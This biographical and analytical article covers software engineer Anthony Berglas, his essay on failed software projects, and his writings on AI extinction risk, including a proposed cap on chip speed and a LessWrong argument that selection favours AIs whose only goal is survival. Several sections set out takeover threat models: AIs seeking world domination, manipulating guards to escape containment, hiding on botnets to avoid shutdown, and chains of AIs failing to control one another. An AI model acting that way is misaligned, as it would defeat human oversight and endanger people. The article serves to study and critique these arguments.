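# Anthony Berglas: software engineer and writer on AI risk

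## Software career and the 2008 essay on failed software projects

Anthony Berglas is an Australian software engineer who has warned since 2008 that artificial intelligence (AI) would probably destroy humanity. Berglas had earlier developed SimpleORM, an open-source library that connects Java programs to databases, and a tool that finds mistakes in spreadsheets. The public record of this career is thin and consists mostly of Berglas's own essays and a self-published book. The rest comes from a few users, resellers and shop listings.

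Berglas warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI), software able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, would bring on the Singularity. This is the point at which machines that improve their own intelligence pass human intelligence and pull rapidly away from it. He holds that humanity would probably not survive the Singularity. This would make AGI an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

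Berglas's main works are these:

- 2003: SimpleORM, which joined the code-hosting site SourceForge on 21 January, according to SourceForge's *SimpleORM* page.
- 2008: the essay *Why it is Important that Software Projects Fail* (2008).
- 2008, with revisions to 2012: the essay *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008).
- 2015: the book *When Computers Can Think* (2015), 484 pages in paperback.
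- Undated: posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, among them *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*.

### Doctorate, spreadsheets and SimpleORM

Berglas signs both essays "Dr". The title was in use by December 2002, when Rajalingham (2002) thanked "Dr Anthony Berglas" of Southern Cross Software Qld in Australia in *The Development of a Structured Methodology for the Construction and Integrity Control*, a University of Greenwich thesis on spreadsheet errors. The essays, the book's shop listings and Rajalingham's thanks do not include the university, subject or year of Berglas's doctorate.

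Rajalingham identifies Berglas as the developer of the Spreadsheet Detective, an add-on for Microsoft Excel. Spreadsheet cells normally show results rather than formulas, so a wrong formula can go unnoticed if its result is plausible. The add-on marks up the sheet to show how the author copied formulas between cells, replaces references such as "A1" with English names, and compares versions of a file. Access Analytic's *The Spreadsheet Detective*, a reseller's sales page, dates the product to 1997 and lists large accounting firms, several banks and the Queensland Treasury among its customers. An A. Berglas, very probably the same person, also wrote a two-page article on spreadsheet errors with P. Hoare for the magazine *Management Accounting* in 1999.

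SimpleORM handles object-relational mapping (ORM), the translation of data between a Java program's objects and the tables of a relational database. An object groups related values with the code that acts on them. Objects are held in memory and lost when the program stops, but the database keeps its tables of rows and columns. Russell's *Bridging the Object-Relational Divide* describes the translation as a bridge. Usually each class, the template for one kind of object, corresponds to a table, each object to a row, and each value in the object to a column. Without an ORM library, a programmer has to write the query that fetches each row and the code that copies its columns into an object, then do the reverse to save a change.

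Two engineers at Wingspan Technology, which had adopted SimpleORM as its main database library, wrote the fullest outside account of it, *Object-Relational Mapping in Java with SimpleORM* (2005), for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. Their example program stores settings in folders, which can be nested. A Folder class declares an ID number, a name and a parent. When the program looks up folder 5, the library finds the row with that ID and returns it as an object. When the program then looks up the folder's parent, the library uses the parent ID stored in that row to load the parent as another object.

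Any such library needs a single definition of which class goes with which table. This can be kept in a separate configuration file, often in the structured text format XML. Berglas put it in the Java classes themselves, so the Folder class also describes the layout of its table. SimpleORM can create new tables from that description, or a programmer can write the description to fit existing tables. The library was 112 KB and depended on no other software, which made it practical for users to step into its code and fix faults themselves. The engineers listed "SimpleORM doesn't do much" among their reasons for choosing it.

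Berglas designed SimpleORM so that it does not hide the database from the programmer, and the engineers took longer to accept this than any other design choice. Many programmers like to load an object from a database, work on it for as long as necessary, and then put it back. SimpleORM does not allow this, because its objects are valid only within the transaction that loaded them. A transaction is a group of database operations that succeed or fail together. Within it, the library loads each row once, holds changes in memory, and writes them out together at the end. The program must then fetch everything again. The engineers admitted to "great discomfort" at first, and thought the library would suit people who already understood databases. They also noted that its method for generating ID numbers automatically worked well on only some database systems. The Dr. Dobb's article is good evidence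 of how SimpleORM works but weaker evidence of how well it works, because the engineers who wrote it were satisfied users who ran no comparison with rival libraries.

### The case for failure

Berglas wrote a library that its users liked for not doing much, and he had a low opinion of software that does more. His 2008 essay on failed software projects starts from the familiar complaint that engineers who set out to build a bridge nearly always finish one, while large teams of programmers can spend a fortune and deliver nothing useful. Berglas argues that society depends on this waste, which others regard as harmful.

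The argument extends Parkinson's law, which C. Northcote Parkinson set out in *The Economist* in 1955, before computers reached the office. Parkinson argued that bureaucracies grow at a rate unrelated to the amount of work they have to do. His examples included the British Admiralty, whose staff grew while the number of ships fell, and the colonial offices, which grew while the empire shrank. "Berglas's corollary" is that no amount of automation will make a bureaucracy noticeably smaller or more efficient.

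As a test case, Berglas chose the Australian Tax Office because its essential function had not changed since before computers. In 1955 clerks reconciled accounts by hand, and typists from a pool had to retype a whole memo to correct an error. By 2007 taxpayers were filing over the web, and most returns were processed without human involvement. Yet the office cost 1.33% of GDP in 1955 and 1.23% in 2007. Berglas divides by GDP to allow for inflation and population growth, and concludes that half a century of automation saved almost nothing.

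Berglas argues that the time software saved tax clerks went into administering more complicated rules. The tax act and its regulations grew from 1,324 pages in 1955 to 15,698 in 2007, nearly twelve times as many. In his account, the size of the tax office depends on what the public will tolerate. If it took much more than 2% of GDP, people would be paying taxes merely to fund tax collection. Anything below 1% is easily affordable, so by Parkinson's law the office grows until it passes that mark. Because its size stays between those limits, working faster only lets it administer more complicated rules, which politicians keep supplying. As an example, Berglas describes a scheme in which the government added $1,500 to the pension savings of people earning less than $28,000 if they contributed $1,000 of their own, which few poor people could spare. Software made it possible to run such a scheme,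 which nobody could have done in 1955.

Berglas concludes that failed software projects limit the growth of rules, since working software lets rules multiply. He estimates that tax law might have passed 150,000 pages if every tax office project had succeeded. Similarly, a bank tried and failed to tie credit card rewards to home loans, so its customers did not have to understand the offer.

One of the essay's examples is a project in which Berglas was "directly involved", a government portal to centralise the issue and payment of official permits and fees, of which more than two hundred had been identified. The project failed completely, at a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. Berglas professes relief, arguing that once the existing permits were automated, officials could have added hundreds more at little cost. Proposals had already ranged from a licence for hairdressing salons to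 a pedestrian permit that would pay for footpaths. The essay does not identify the government, the year or Berglas's role, but this example is its most direct evidence of what their career involved.

Parts of the essay are plainly a joke, but its underlying claim, that office software has done little for real productivity, looks sincere. In the abstract, Berglas offers to relieve project managers of guilt, since they have "subconsciously devoted their careers" to failure. Berglas answers the obvious objection, that a government could save the money by never starting these projects, by saying that the spending keeps a great many consultants in work. In the last paragraph, Berglas warns readers not to mistake the article for satire. The bibliography of Berglas's AI essay lists the article, with no hint of a joke, as one that "concludes we do not really need computers at all". This belief is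 relevant to the later warning about AI because a writer who holds it will think that giving up faster computers is a small loss.

If the claim is meant seriously, its own examples weaken it. Berglas chose the tax office because its function had not changed, but then describes two new functions, the pension scheme and a goods and services tax, dismissing the latter as income tax under a second set of rules. The office therefore does more than it did in 1955, and some of the extra 14,000 pages must record things that voters wanted done. Berglas also asks whether the modern office could manage without computers on the same budget, and answers "obviously, yes", but two pages later calls it infeasible to administer the current act with 1955 technology. Both statements can be true only if the law also returns to its 1955 length.

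The wider claim about living standards is even less well supported. Productivity growth of 1% a year from 1955 to 2007 compounds to about 68%, which Berglas calculates is enough to earn a 1955 income in three days a week. Couples plainly do not live like that, so Berglas infers that productivity never rose. But people may have spent the gain on better goods or more expensive houses instead of taking more free time. Berglas's own reference list includes a Reserve Bank of Australia article entitled "Australia's Strong Productivity Growth: Will it be Sustained?", but Berglas does not address it in the argument.

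### The tax office figures

The essay relies mostly on its tax office comparison, but the figures in that comparison are inconsistent. Berglas gives the office's 1955 cost as A£66.7 million in the text but as £6,670,000, a tenth as much, in a table row mislabelled "GDP". He calculated the table's cost per page (£5,030) from the smaller figure, but its final row, which relates cost to both GDP and pages, from the percentage that corresponds to the larger one. Another online copy of *Why it is Important that Software Projects Fail* has an extra line of text but the same two figures, so the discrepancy remained after at least one round of editing.

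Only the larger sum fits the 1.33%. It implies a GDP of about A£5 billion. The smaller would imply A£500 million, or some £55 a year for each of roughly nine million Australians, which is not believable. That still leaves open what the office cost. Berglas may have lost a zero in the table, or may have had the right sum there and misplaced a decimal point when working out the percentage. With GDP held at A£5 billion, the two possibilities look like this:

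| | 1955, if the cost was A£66.7 million | 1955, if the cost was A£6.67 million | 2007, at A$11.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP | 1.33% | 0.13% | 1.23% |
| Pages of tax law | 1,324 | 1,324 | 15,698 |
| Cost per page | £50,400 | £5,040 | $726,000 |
| Share of GDP per thousand pages | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

If the larger sum is right, the damage is slight. The cost per page needs correcting and the main comparison stands.

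If the smaller sum is right, the office's share of GDP rose about ninefold while computers spread through it. That would fit Parkinson's view and the bare claim that automation does not shrink bureaucracies, but it would contradict Berglas's explanation. The share would not have stayed between 1% and 2% for fifty years, so the limits of public tolerance could not have been holding it there. The improvement in cost per page of law, almost thirteenfold on Berglas's figures, would drop to about 1.3 times. The office would have produced its longer rulebook almost entirely by spending more, and the failed software projects would have protected almost no one.

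The 2007 figure is also in doubt. The official sources in Berglas's reference list stop at 2001, so none of them can support a budget of A$11.4 billion six years later. The sum also looks high. If taxes take about a quarter of GDP, an office that costs 1.23% of GDP spends nearly five cents to collect each dollar. Suppose, for illustration, that the true running cost was a quarter of what Berglas gives, or 0.3% of GDP. If the 1955 share was 1.33%, that would be a large saving, and the corollary would fail in the case Berglas chose to prove it. If the 1955 share was 0.13%, the office would have more than doubled its share of the economy despite its computers.

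## The 2008 essay on AI and the proposal to stop making faster computers

Berglas wrote the first version of *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* in 2008. The text now online is the ninth draft, dated January 2012, so some of its figures and forecasts may date from after 2008. Berglas proposes a law against making faster computer chips to delay the Singularity by depriving an AI of processing power.

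### Reading and motive

Berglas does not say how they came to the subject. The oldest textbook in the essay's annotated bibliography is Patrick Winston's *Artificial Intelligence*, from the late 1970s, which Berglas calls "inspirational". The bibliography also includes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard undergraduate textbook and Allan Ramsay's graduate text on logic and theorem proving. Judging from these books, Berglas seems to have learned AI when it mostly meant writing rules and proving theorems.

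The bibliography also lists earlier writers on superintelligent machines. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the word "Singularity" in 1993. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, described the danger in 2006. In 2007 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used economics to work out what goals a self-improving AI would have. Berglas objects that evolution drives economic behaviour. He states that the essay's own ideas arose "largely independently of Vinge and Yudkowsky". The only evidence for this is his word, but it is plausible, because neither the stress on evolution nor the ban on chips comes from those two. The central idea, that a machine could program its successor, had been in print since Good's paper.

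Berglas takes seriously the view that it would not matter if AI replaced people. On this view, worms evolved into apes and apes into people, so AI would be one more step, and it might last for millennia, whereas people would probably wreck the earth in a few centuries. Love is only a trait that evolved because it was useful. Berglas replies that they have two little daughters, that their love for them "is real to me" whatever its origin, and that AI means the daughters' death. This reply expresses Berglas's values but does not refute the view. Someone who cared more about intelligence than about their family could accept the whole essay and still welcome AI replacing people.

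### From brains to domination

Berglas argues that, unless one believes in the supernatural, human intelligence comes from electrochemical processes, so a physical thing such as a machine could be intelligent too. This settles whether AGI is possible but not when it will arrive. He briefly dismisses two objections. The first relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some truths have no proof, and he replies that people are not omniscient either. The second is the physicist Roger Penrose's view that intelligence needs quantum computing. Berglas thinks it most unlikely that brains work that way.

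Berglas then discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI writes a better version of itself, which then writes a better one, and so on. He reasons that if people can build a machine about as intelligent as themselves, the machine can understand its own design and improve a copy. No earlier technology, such as the aeroplane, could design its own successor. One gap in this reasoning is that a machine as clever as one person is not as clever as the many people who built it. Copying the software onto every computer its owner can get partly closes this gap, because one artificial programmer can soon become a large team.

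Berglas compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each atom that splits causes more than one other to split. Suppose that each unit of improvement in an AI makes possible r further units. If r is below 1, the gains shrink at every round and add up to a finite total, 1/(1 − r). If r is 1 or more, they add up without limit. Berglas assumes the second case, reasoning that a smarter machine is better at making itself smarter. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggest to sustain itself. That corresponds roughly to an r between 0.1 and 0.2, so each initial gain would lead to further gains totaling only 11% to 25% of its size. Naam adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have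 repeatedly underestimated AI.

The essay's own example fits slower self-improvement better than explosive self-improvement. Berglas invents an interview with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which HAL recalls finding 10,345 errors in its program, then 234 more (about 2% as many) after running the corrected version, and then none. HAL does keep improving, but partly by designing better hardware for itself, which a hardware limit would prevent.

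Berglas then argues that if there were many AIs, and just one had both the goal of dominating the world and the ability to do it, it would. He writes that an AI good at world domination "would, by definition, be good at world domination". This argument predicts domination only if such an AI is likely to exist, and Berglas gives two reasons to expect one. The first is that control over one's surroundings is an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps an agent achieve other goals. An AI whose task was to study the universe, or even to prolong human life, would have to stay in existence and acquire resources. The second is that people are competitive and will want AIs that beat rival politicians, companies and nations. The second reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory of AIs' goals. Neither reason shows that one AI would get far enough ahead to defeat all the others together.

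Berglas argues that people could not simply turn off an AI running on a computer that belongs to another company or government. Criminals already run botnets, networks of other people's computers under their secret control, and these are hard to remove even though their software is not intelligent. A team could lock its AI in a room without the internet, but the AI would soon become very good at manipulating people. Even if that team kept its AI contained, a less disciplined team would build one that escaped. Because one team's precautions cannot prevent this, Berglas looks for a remedy outside the laboratory.

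### The brain and the genome

How soon this might happen depends on whether computers are powerful enough and on how hard the program is to write. Berglas roughly estimates both.

Berglas estimates the brain's computing power from speech recognition, a fairly intelligent task that a desktop computer could already do almost as well as a person. He guesses that the brain areas that handle speech take up well over 0.01% of the brain's volume. At 0.01%, ten thousand desktops would equal a whole brain, and a larger share would lower that number, to a hundred desktops at 1%. The estimate assumes that equal volumes of brain do equal amounts of computing. It also assumes that the desktop does everything those areas do, which makes the brain look weaker than it is, because they help people understand and produce speech as well as recognise words.

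Berglas also gives the numbers needed to compare the brain with ten thousand desktop computers, but does not make the comparison. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with some 7,000 connections and firing roughly 200 times a second, which gives 1.4 × 10¹⁷ signals a second. This is an upper limit, because most neurons fire much less often. Ten thousand desktops at three billion operations a second perform only 3 × 10¹³, nearly five thousand times less. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who has also proposed a limit on computing power, gives a figure between the two. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) puts the brain very roughly at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic, per second. Large AI data centres now exceed all three figures, so Berglas was right that hardware would not be an obstacle for long. The spread between the figures still matters for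 deciding how slow a computer must be to be safe.

Berglas uses DNA to estimate the size of the program. The human genome holds about 700 megabytes (MB) of data, which would fit on a compact disc. Berglas supposes that 10% of the genes relate to intelligence, that 1.5% of the DNA encodes genes, and that human and chimpanzee genes differ by 1%. The product is 700 MB × 10% × 1.5% × 1%, or about 0.01 MB, equivalent to four or five pages of text. Berglas concludes that "a very few clever insights" might solve AI quite suddenly, and that superhuman intelligence might be little harder to reach than human intelligence.

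The 10% is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the DNA outside genes, some of which Berglas admits is important. Berglas estimates that humans and chimpanzees differ by 5% in this DNA. With the same 10% guess, that adds 700 MB × 98.5% × 5% × 10%, or about 3.4 MB, more than three hundred times the original answer. The total is still small for software, so the claim about size holds.

The conclusion about difficulty does not follow from the small genetic difference between people and chimpanzees. That difference is a set of edits to a brain that already worked, and a short edit can be very hard to find. There are about 2 to the power of 84,000 ways to fill 0.01 MB, and evolution took millions of years to arrive at one that worked. The genome also needs a living cell to carry out its instructions, and the resulting brain needs years of experience to become intelligent.

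### The hardware limit

The program might be short enough for almost anyone to write. Berglas thinks that once the field comes close to AGI, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish the job, and that no law could stop them. Berglas would instead make it illegal to build faster chips, because a chip factory needs large investments, ultra-pure silicon, extremely precise machinery and many kinds of specialist, so nobody can run one in a garage.

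Berglas's precedent is nuclear fuel. A bomb is relatively easy to make with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but the fuel is very hard to make, and governments control it. "That is why we are alive today," Berglas writes. Berglas argues that the public would reject even a safe, cheap car that ran on plutonium, because nobody would want plutonium scattered through society. The comparison works for manufacture but is weaker for what happens afterwards, because few people have ever owned plutonium, while fast chips were already in most homes and offices when Berglas wrote.

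Berglas recognizes that existing computers may already be powerful enough for AGI, especially when linked together, and so would ideally weaken new processors and destroy old ones. The suggested limit is 10 megahertz with 1 MB of memory, about the power of a desktop in 1990 and, by Berglas's estimate, a thousandth of the power of a current one. This goes much further than a ban on faster chips, because it would take away computers that nearly everybody already uses. Even then, Berglas hoped only to delay annihilation by "a few decades or centuries".

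Berglas's own estimates partly support this level. If ten thousand desktops match a brain, it would take ten million of the weaker machines, and a botnet of that size over slow connections would be clumsy at best. The memory limit is more worrying. Without its final step, the comparison with chimpanzees, the DNA calculation gives 700 MB × 10% × 1.5%, or 1.05 MB, for all the genes concerned with intelligence, almost exactly the memory Berglas would allow. What a mind learns would take up far more room, but anyone who trusts the DNA estimate has a reason to set the limit lower.

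The other half of Berglas's case is that people would lose little under the limit. Berglas could draw on the essay on failed software projects, which is critical of office computing. In the AI essay they add that word processors, spreadsheets, databases and email all existed by the 1980s, and that later software merely became slow enough to use up the faster hardware. The only likely loss they name is high-definition games.

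This is too optimistic, even setting aside the doubtful tax office figures. Berglas limited the complaint about productivity to office work and contrasted it with farming, where the tractor and the combine harvester cut agriculture from over 80% of GDP to under 5%. So by Berglas's own account, machines that do physical or technical work can bring real gains. Fast chips now run medical scanners, weather forecasts and engineering simulations, which the argument about offices does not cover.

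### Friendly AI and the chain of AIs

Berglas considered two rival remedies that would allow the machines to be built but try to make them safe. Yudkowsky proposed a "Friendly" AI, programmed not to harm people. If it came first, its head start in self-improvement might let it prevent unfriendly ones. Berglas called this "probably just wishful thinking", arguing that the AI would gain nothing from it and that the force of evolution is too strong.

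The first reason assumes that an AI has interests of its own before anyone gives it goals. If its programmers made it care about people, helping them would be in its own interest. Evolution by selection needs competitors, and in Yudkowsky's scenario none can catch up with the first AI. Berglas's imaginary HAL also suggests how an AI could stay friendly. HAL judges each possible change to its emotions from its state before the change, so an AI that began friendly and used the same method would reject a change that made it hostile. The remaining objection is that it is difficult in practice to get the goals right the first time in a mind that nobody can understand. Berglas adds that a hardware limit would give researchers more time to work on Friendly AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, now also favours restriction. In *An International Agreement to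 Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping current safe uses.

Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, suggested a chain of AIs in 2007. The first would be only a little smarter than people, so they could control it. It would control a second, slightly smarter AI, and so on. Berglas answers that a less intelligent machine is unlikely to control a more intelligent one, "let alone in a chain". But control does not always require equal intelligence, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A simple program can verify a mathematical proof that it could never have discovered. Berglas's objection to the chain is stronger, because one failure breaks it. If each link had a 99% chance of holding, a chain of twenty would hold only about 82% of the time.

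### The forecasts against 2026

Berglas admired the "uncanny ability" of neural networks to learn from noisy data, but thought the "unintelligible arrays of numbers" they learn would probably be of limited use for higher-level reasoning. Berglas expected progress from a mixture of formal logic, Bayesian networks (which calculate with probabilities), decision trees and some neural networks. This forecast was wrong. Aguirre reports that by 2024 neural networks performed about as well as many people on tests of mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming. Berglas's criticism that the numbers are unintelligible has held up better, and it makes the warning more serious because people cannot inspect the systems that reason.

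The small team of clever programmers did not finish the job either. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the largest training runs grew a hundred-million-fold over ten years. A few insights mattered, and the program that trains a neural network is short compared with the numbers it produces, but the insights were useful only with enormous computing power. Chips turned out to be the scarce resource, which counts against the conclusion Berglas drew from DNA and in favour of his proposed limit on hardware.

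The best evidence on machines that program comes from the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how far the company's AI agents speed up its own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to hand over. But the agents failed 75% of tasks involving complex code for running models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

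The loop that Berglas described has therefore begun, with people still in it. Researchers at OpenAI told the company that its coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The leap from "barely intelligent to hyper intelligent in a very short period" has not happened so far. According to The Rundown AI, the evaluation group METR found that models at Anthropic were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A near doubling is a large effect, but it is compatible with both Naam's weak loop and the early stage of Berglas's explosion.

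### A modern cap on computing power

The idea of controlling AI through its hardware has since become a detailed policy proposal. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a limit based on reasoning similar to Berglas's, though there is no evidence that one influenced the other. Both writers reason that chips are easier to control than ideas, and both take the control of nuclear materials as a model.

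| | Berglas | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit applies to | Every processor | The computation used to train an AI model, and the speed at which it runs |
| Level | No faster chips; ideally 10 megahertz and 1 MB | 10²⁷ FLOP for training; 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running |
| Enforcement | A ban on manufacture | Registration of large training runs, controls built into AI chips, and an international agency |
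| What people keep | Office software of about 1990 | Ordinary computers, and AI that stays under human control |

Aguirre would begin with a pause in the United States on training runs above the limit. Companies would then have to register any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A large cluster of AI chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, so the authorities could stop it by withholding permission. Finally, the United States, China and other chip-making countries would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms became more efficient, which a fixed ban on chips would not allow. Aguirre's plan would burden the public far less than Berglas's, but it needs continuous monitoring and depends on AGI requiring a great deal of computing power.

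The two approaches disagree mainly about whether it does. Aguirre's training limit is about a hundred times the computation used to train GPT-4, and his running limit is at least ten thousand times the speed he thinks such a model needs to keep up with human thought. Others think much less computing power would be dangerous. The LessWrong post *Is it possible to prevent AGI* cites an estimate by the researcher Steve Byrnes that AGI could probably run on a single high-end graphics card, and one by Yudkowsky that a home computer from 1995 would be enough. Cogliati (2025), in *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?*, proposes almost the same machine as Berglas, with 8 megahertz and 512 kilobytes, and would gladly trade a modern computer for one if that removed the danger. If Yudkowsky's figure is right, a limit like Aguirre's would leave machines capable of AGI in hundreds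 of millions of homes, and only something close to Berglas's 1990 desktop would be slow enough.

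## The argument from natural selection and the 2015 book

In the 2012 draft, Berglas gives two reasons why an AI would want to survive. The first is that controlling its environment is a subgoal of almost any other goal it could have. The second comes from evolution. Intelligences that die are gone, so those that remain will be good at surviving, a point Berglas calls "very tautological". In the LessWrong post *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas rejects the first reason and relies entirely on the second. Berglas now treats existence as the one super goal, which underlies all other goals and is not a means to any of them.

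Berglas wrote the post before the book came out in February 2015, and in the post he invited readers to review a late draft. One comment gives the post's score on 15 October but not the year, which was almost certainly 2014.

### Existence as the only goal

The post attacks the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. On this view, one very intelligent AI might want to help humanity and another to make as many paper clips as possible, and the second would not come to see its goal as silly, however intelligent it was. *General purpose intelligence*, a paper defending the thesis, is mainly a reply to people who assume that a clever enough AI would discover the right morality.

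Omohundro and later Bostrom argued that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and becoming smarter. An AI whose goal is to make paper clips also has a reason to protect that goal, because a future version without it would make no paper clips. This offers some hope for safety, since an AI that started with a good goal would use its growing intelligence to keep that goal.

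Berglas thinks existence is the only goal that can last. They argue that an apple tree does not have the goal of making apples. Its genes persist because people look after trees that produce juicy fruit. Similarly, an AI makes paper clips only because its owners would otherwise turn it off, and that reason disappears once people lose control of it. If a random error made one of several superintelligent paper-clip makers lose its goal, it would no longer use resources on paper clips, so over time it would become better at surviving than the others and displace them. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. Someone skilful may keep it up for a long time, but eventually a puff of wind will knock it over, and it will never stand up again by itself.

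Berglas gives no numbers, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose that one in a million AIs lacks the paper-clip goal, and that these AIs grow in number 1% faster per period than the rest. After *t* periods, the ratio of AIs without the goal to those with it is about 1.01ᵗ divided by a million. AIs without the goal make up half the population after about 1,390 periods and 99% after another 460. If a period is a day, this takes about five years in total. So even a small handicap can eliminate a goal, provided that the handicap is real and lasts.

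The calculation also assumes that the new kind survives its early periods, when it is rare. As one commenter pointed out, which genes spread depends on luck as well as usefulness. In a standard model from population genetics, a single new variant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of escaping early extinction. If the same held for AIs, the error in Berglas's story might have to happen about fifty times before it spread.

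### The comments on LessWrong

The post scored −13, with 24% of votes positive, which works out to six votes for it and nineteen against. Berglas protested that it was "certainly not a troll". Some readers complained about its length and unsupported statements, but others engaged with the argument in detail.

One long comment distinguished between having a goal at a given moment and keeping it through years of self-improvement. Berglas replied that the thesis was "obviously sound for an instant" and that the issue was whether goals are stable. His reply largely contradicts the post's title, because the thesis is about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes the usual arguments for it as attempts to show only that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible. A paper-clip maker that always loses to its rivals is still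 a possible mind. But Berglas's remaining claim, about which goals last under competition, matters more for safety because, as the same commenter observed, an AI that wants paper clips for only a nanosecond is not a threat.

A later LessWrong post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, makes only this narrower claim. It grants that reason alone cannot compel a mind to adopt a goal, but argues that competition favours agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent. The post holds that selection ultimately converges on intelligence, whereas Berglas holds that it converges on existence.

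Other readers doubted that an AI would lose its goal. One argued that a paper-clip maker would spend resources guarding its goal and would destroy AIs with competing goals while they were young, because this would lead to more paper clips in the long run. Copying errors are easy to guard against, since a program can compare a copy with the original and delete the copy if they differ. Redesign is harder because an improved version is supposed to differ from the old one, so the AI has to predict how a mind cleverer than itself will behave. One commenter doubted that it could do this reliably. Berglas's argument would therefore be stronger if the AI lost its goal during self-improvement instead of through the random error described in the post.

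In the most damaging exchange, a reader who sympathised with Berglas asked how an AI that divides its effort between growing and making paper clips could keep up with one that only grows. The answer was that this depends on how much the AI prefers a paper clip today to one tomorrow. A patient AI could grow as fast as its rivals and make no paper clips until it had beaten them. In the calculation above, its handicap would fall from 1% to nothing, and the AIs without the goal would remain one in a million. (With a handicap of 0.01%, they would need about 138,000 periods to reach half the population.) Competition would then eliminate impatient AIs, whatever their final goals were.

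Readers also questioned what Berglas meant by a goal. Berglas writes that the chess program Deep Blue was not conscious, but that its programmers would have turned it off if it had played badly, so its chess served the goal of existing. A commenter replied that Deep Blue had no such goal in the ordinary sense, and that programmers could build an AI to do one task and then shut down. When someone else asked whether a rock's goal is to exist, Berglas said no, because a rock is passive, whereas a worm produces offspring like itself. Reproduction explains why worms still exist, but not what they want. Selection might leave only AIs that act as if they wanted to survive, but the same is true of toasters, since people throw out the ones that don't work.

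Berglas challenged readers to name a human goal that does not serve survival or reproduction. One reader suggested suicide, sacrificing oneself for strangers and choosing celibacy, and added that if "survival" is broad enough to cover these, it cannot be used to predict whether an AI would survive by befriending people or by eliminating them. Berglas called the counterexamples good and promised to use them, but answered that such behaviour is rare. That does not answer the reader's second point. Berglas's own book extracts support that point with the example of farm animals, which survive by having whatever traits their owners want, so "a horse should be fast, a pig should be fat".

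### Competition inside a single AI

Berglas accepts that if one AI defeated all the others, natural selection would have nothing left to act on, but doubts that this would last. In the comments, Berglas argues that an AI controlling the world would have to run as many partly independent processes on many computers, and would almost certainly break up to some extent. Its parts would compete because there would never be enough hardware for every program.

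In Berglas's account, an AI's software components compete as genes do. If an AI acquires a better theorem prover, the old one in effect dies, whether a person or the AI itself replaces it. An AI could exchange components within minutes, whereas people receive their genes once. Berglas imagines three AIs, Alice, Bob and Carol, who share improvements until they are nearly the same AI running on several computers. Then Alice develops a component for game theory and keeps it secret to dominate the others. Bob and Carol defeat her, take over her hardware and install her component in themselves. Meanwhile, a computer that has lost contact with the rest develops in its own way and becomes a fourth AI, Dave. Berglas concludes that it may make no sense to count AIs.

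The theorem prover is a poor example for Berglas's purpose. The new prover wins because it proves theorems better, which helps the AI with whatever it is trying to do, including making paper clips. For competition between components to destroy the AI's goal, a component would have to spread while working against that goal, and the AI would have to miss it or fail to stop it. Cancer cells do something similar when they multiply at the expense of the body despite its defences. Berglas therefore describes a real possibility, but he gives little reason to think it nearly certain, especially in an AI that can inspect and rewrite its own parts.

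### *When Computers Can Think*

*When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* came out as a $2.99 e-book on 28 February 2015, and the paperback followed on 8 March through the self-publishing service CreateSpace. Berglas wrote the book for a general audience and included a "semi-technical" survey of AI for students and other non-experts.

The book begins with arguments for and against the idea that computers will eventually think, and discusses what words such as "creative" and "self aware" mean. The second and longest part surveys AI techniques: logic, Bayesian expert systems, vision, speech, robotics and computational neuroscience. Berglas included this survey so that readers could judge predictions against real technology. The publisher's description does not mention artificial neural networks, the technique behind today's leading systems, though the book may cover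 them.

The extracts on LessWrong refer to a third part about the origins of motives in animals and machines. Several of them discuss how an AI's circumstances would differ from a person's. Berglas imagines a teleporter that scans a passenger, prints an exact copy at the destination and then kills the original. Few people would step into it, but software already moves between computers in much this way. An AI would not die of old age, so it would not need children, and Berglas infers that it would never feel love for a child, a spouse or a parent. He also sees no obvious motive for altruism, because an AI could absorb other AIs instead of living among them in a tribe. It might still want a reputation for honesty when dealing with powerful equals.

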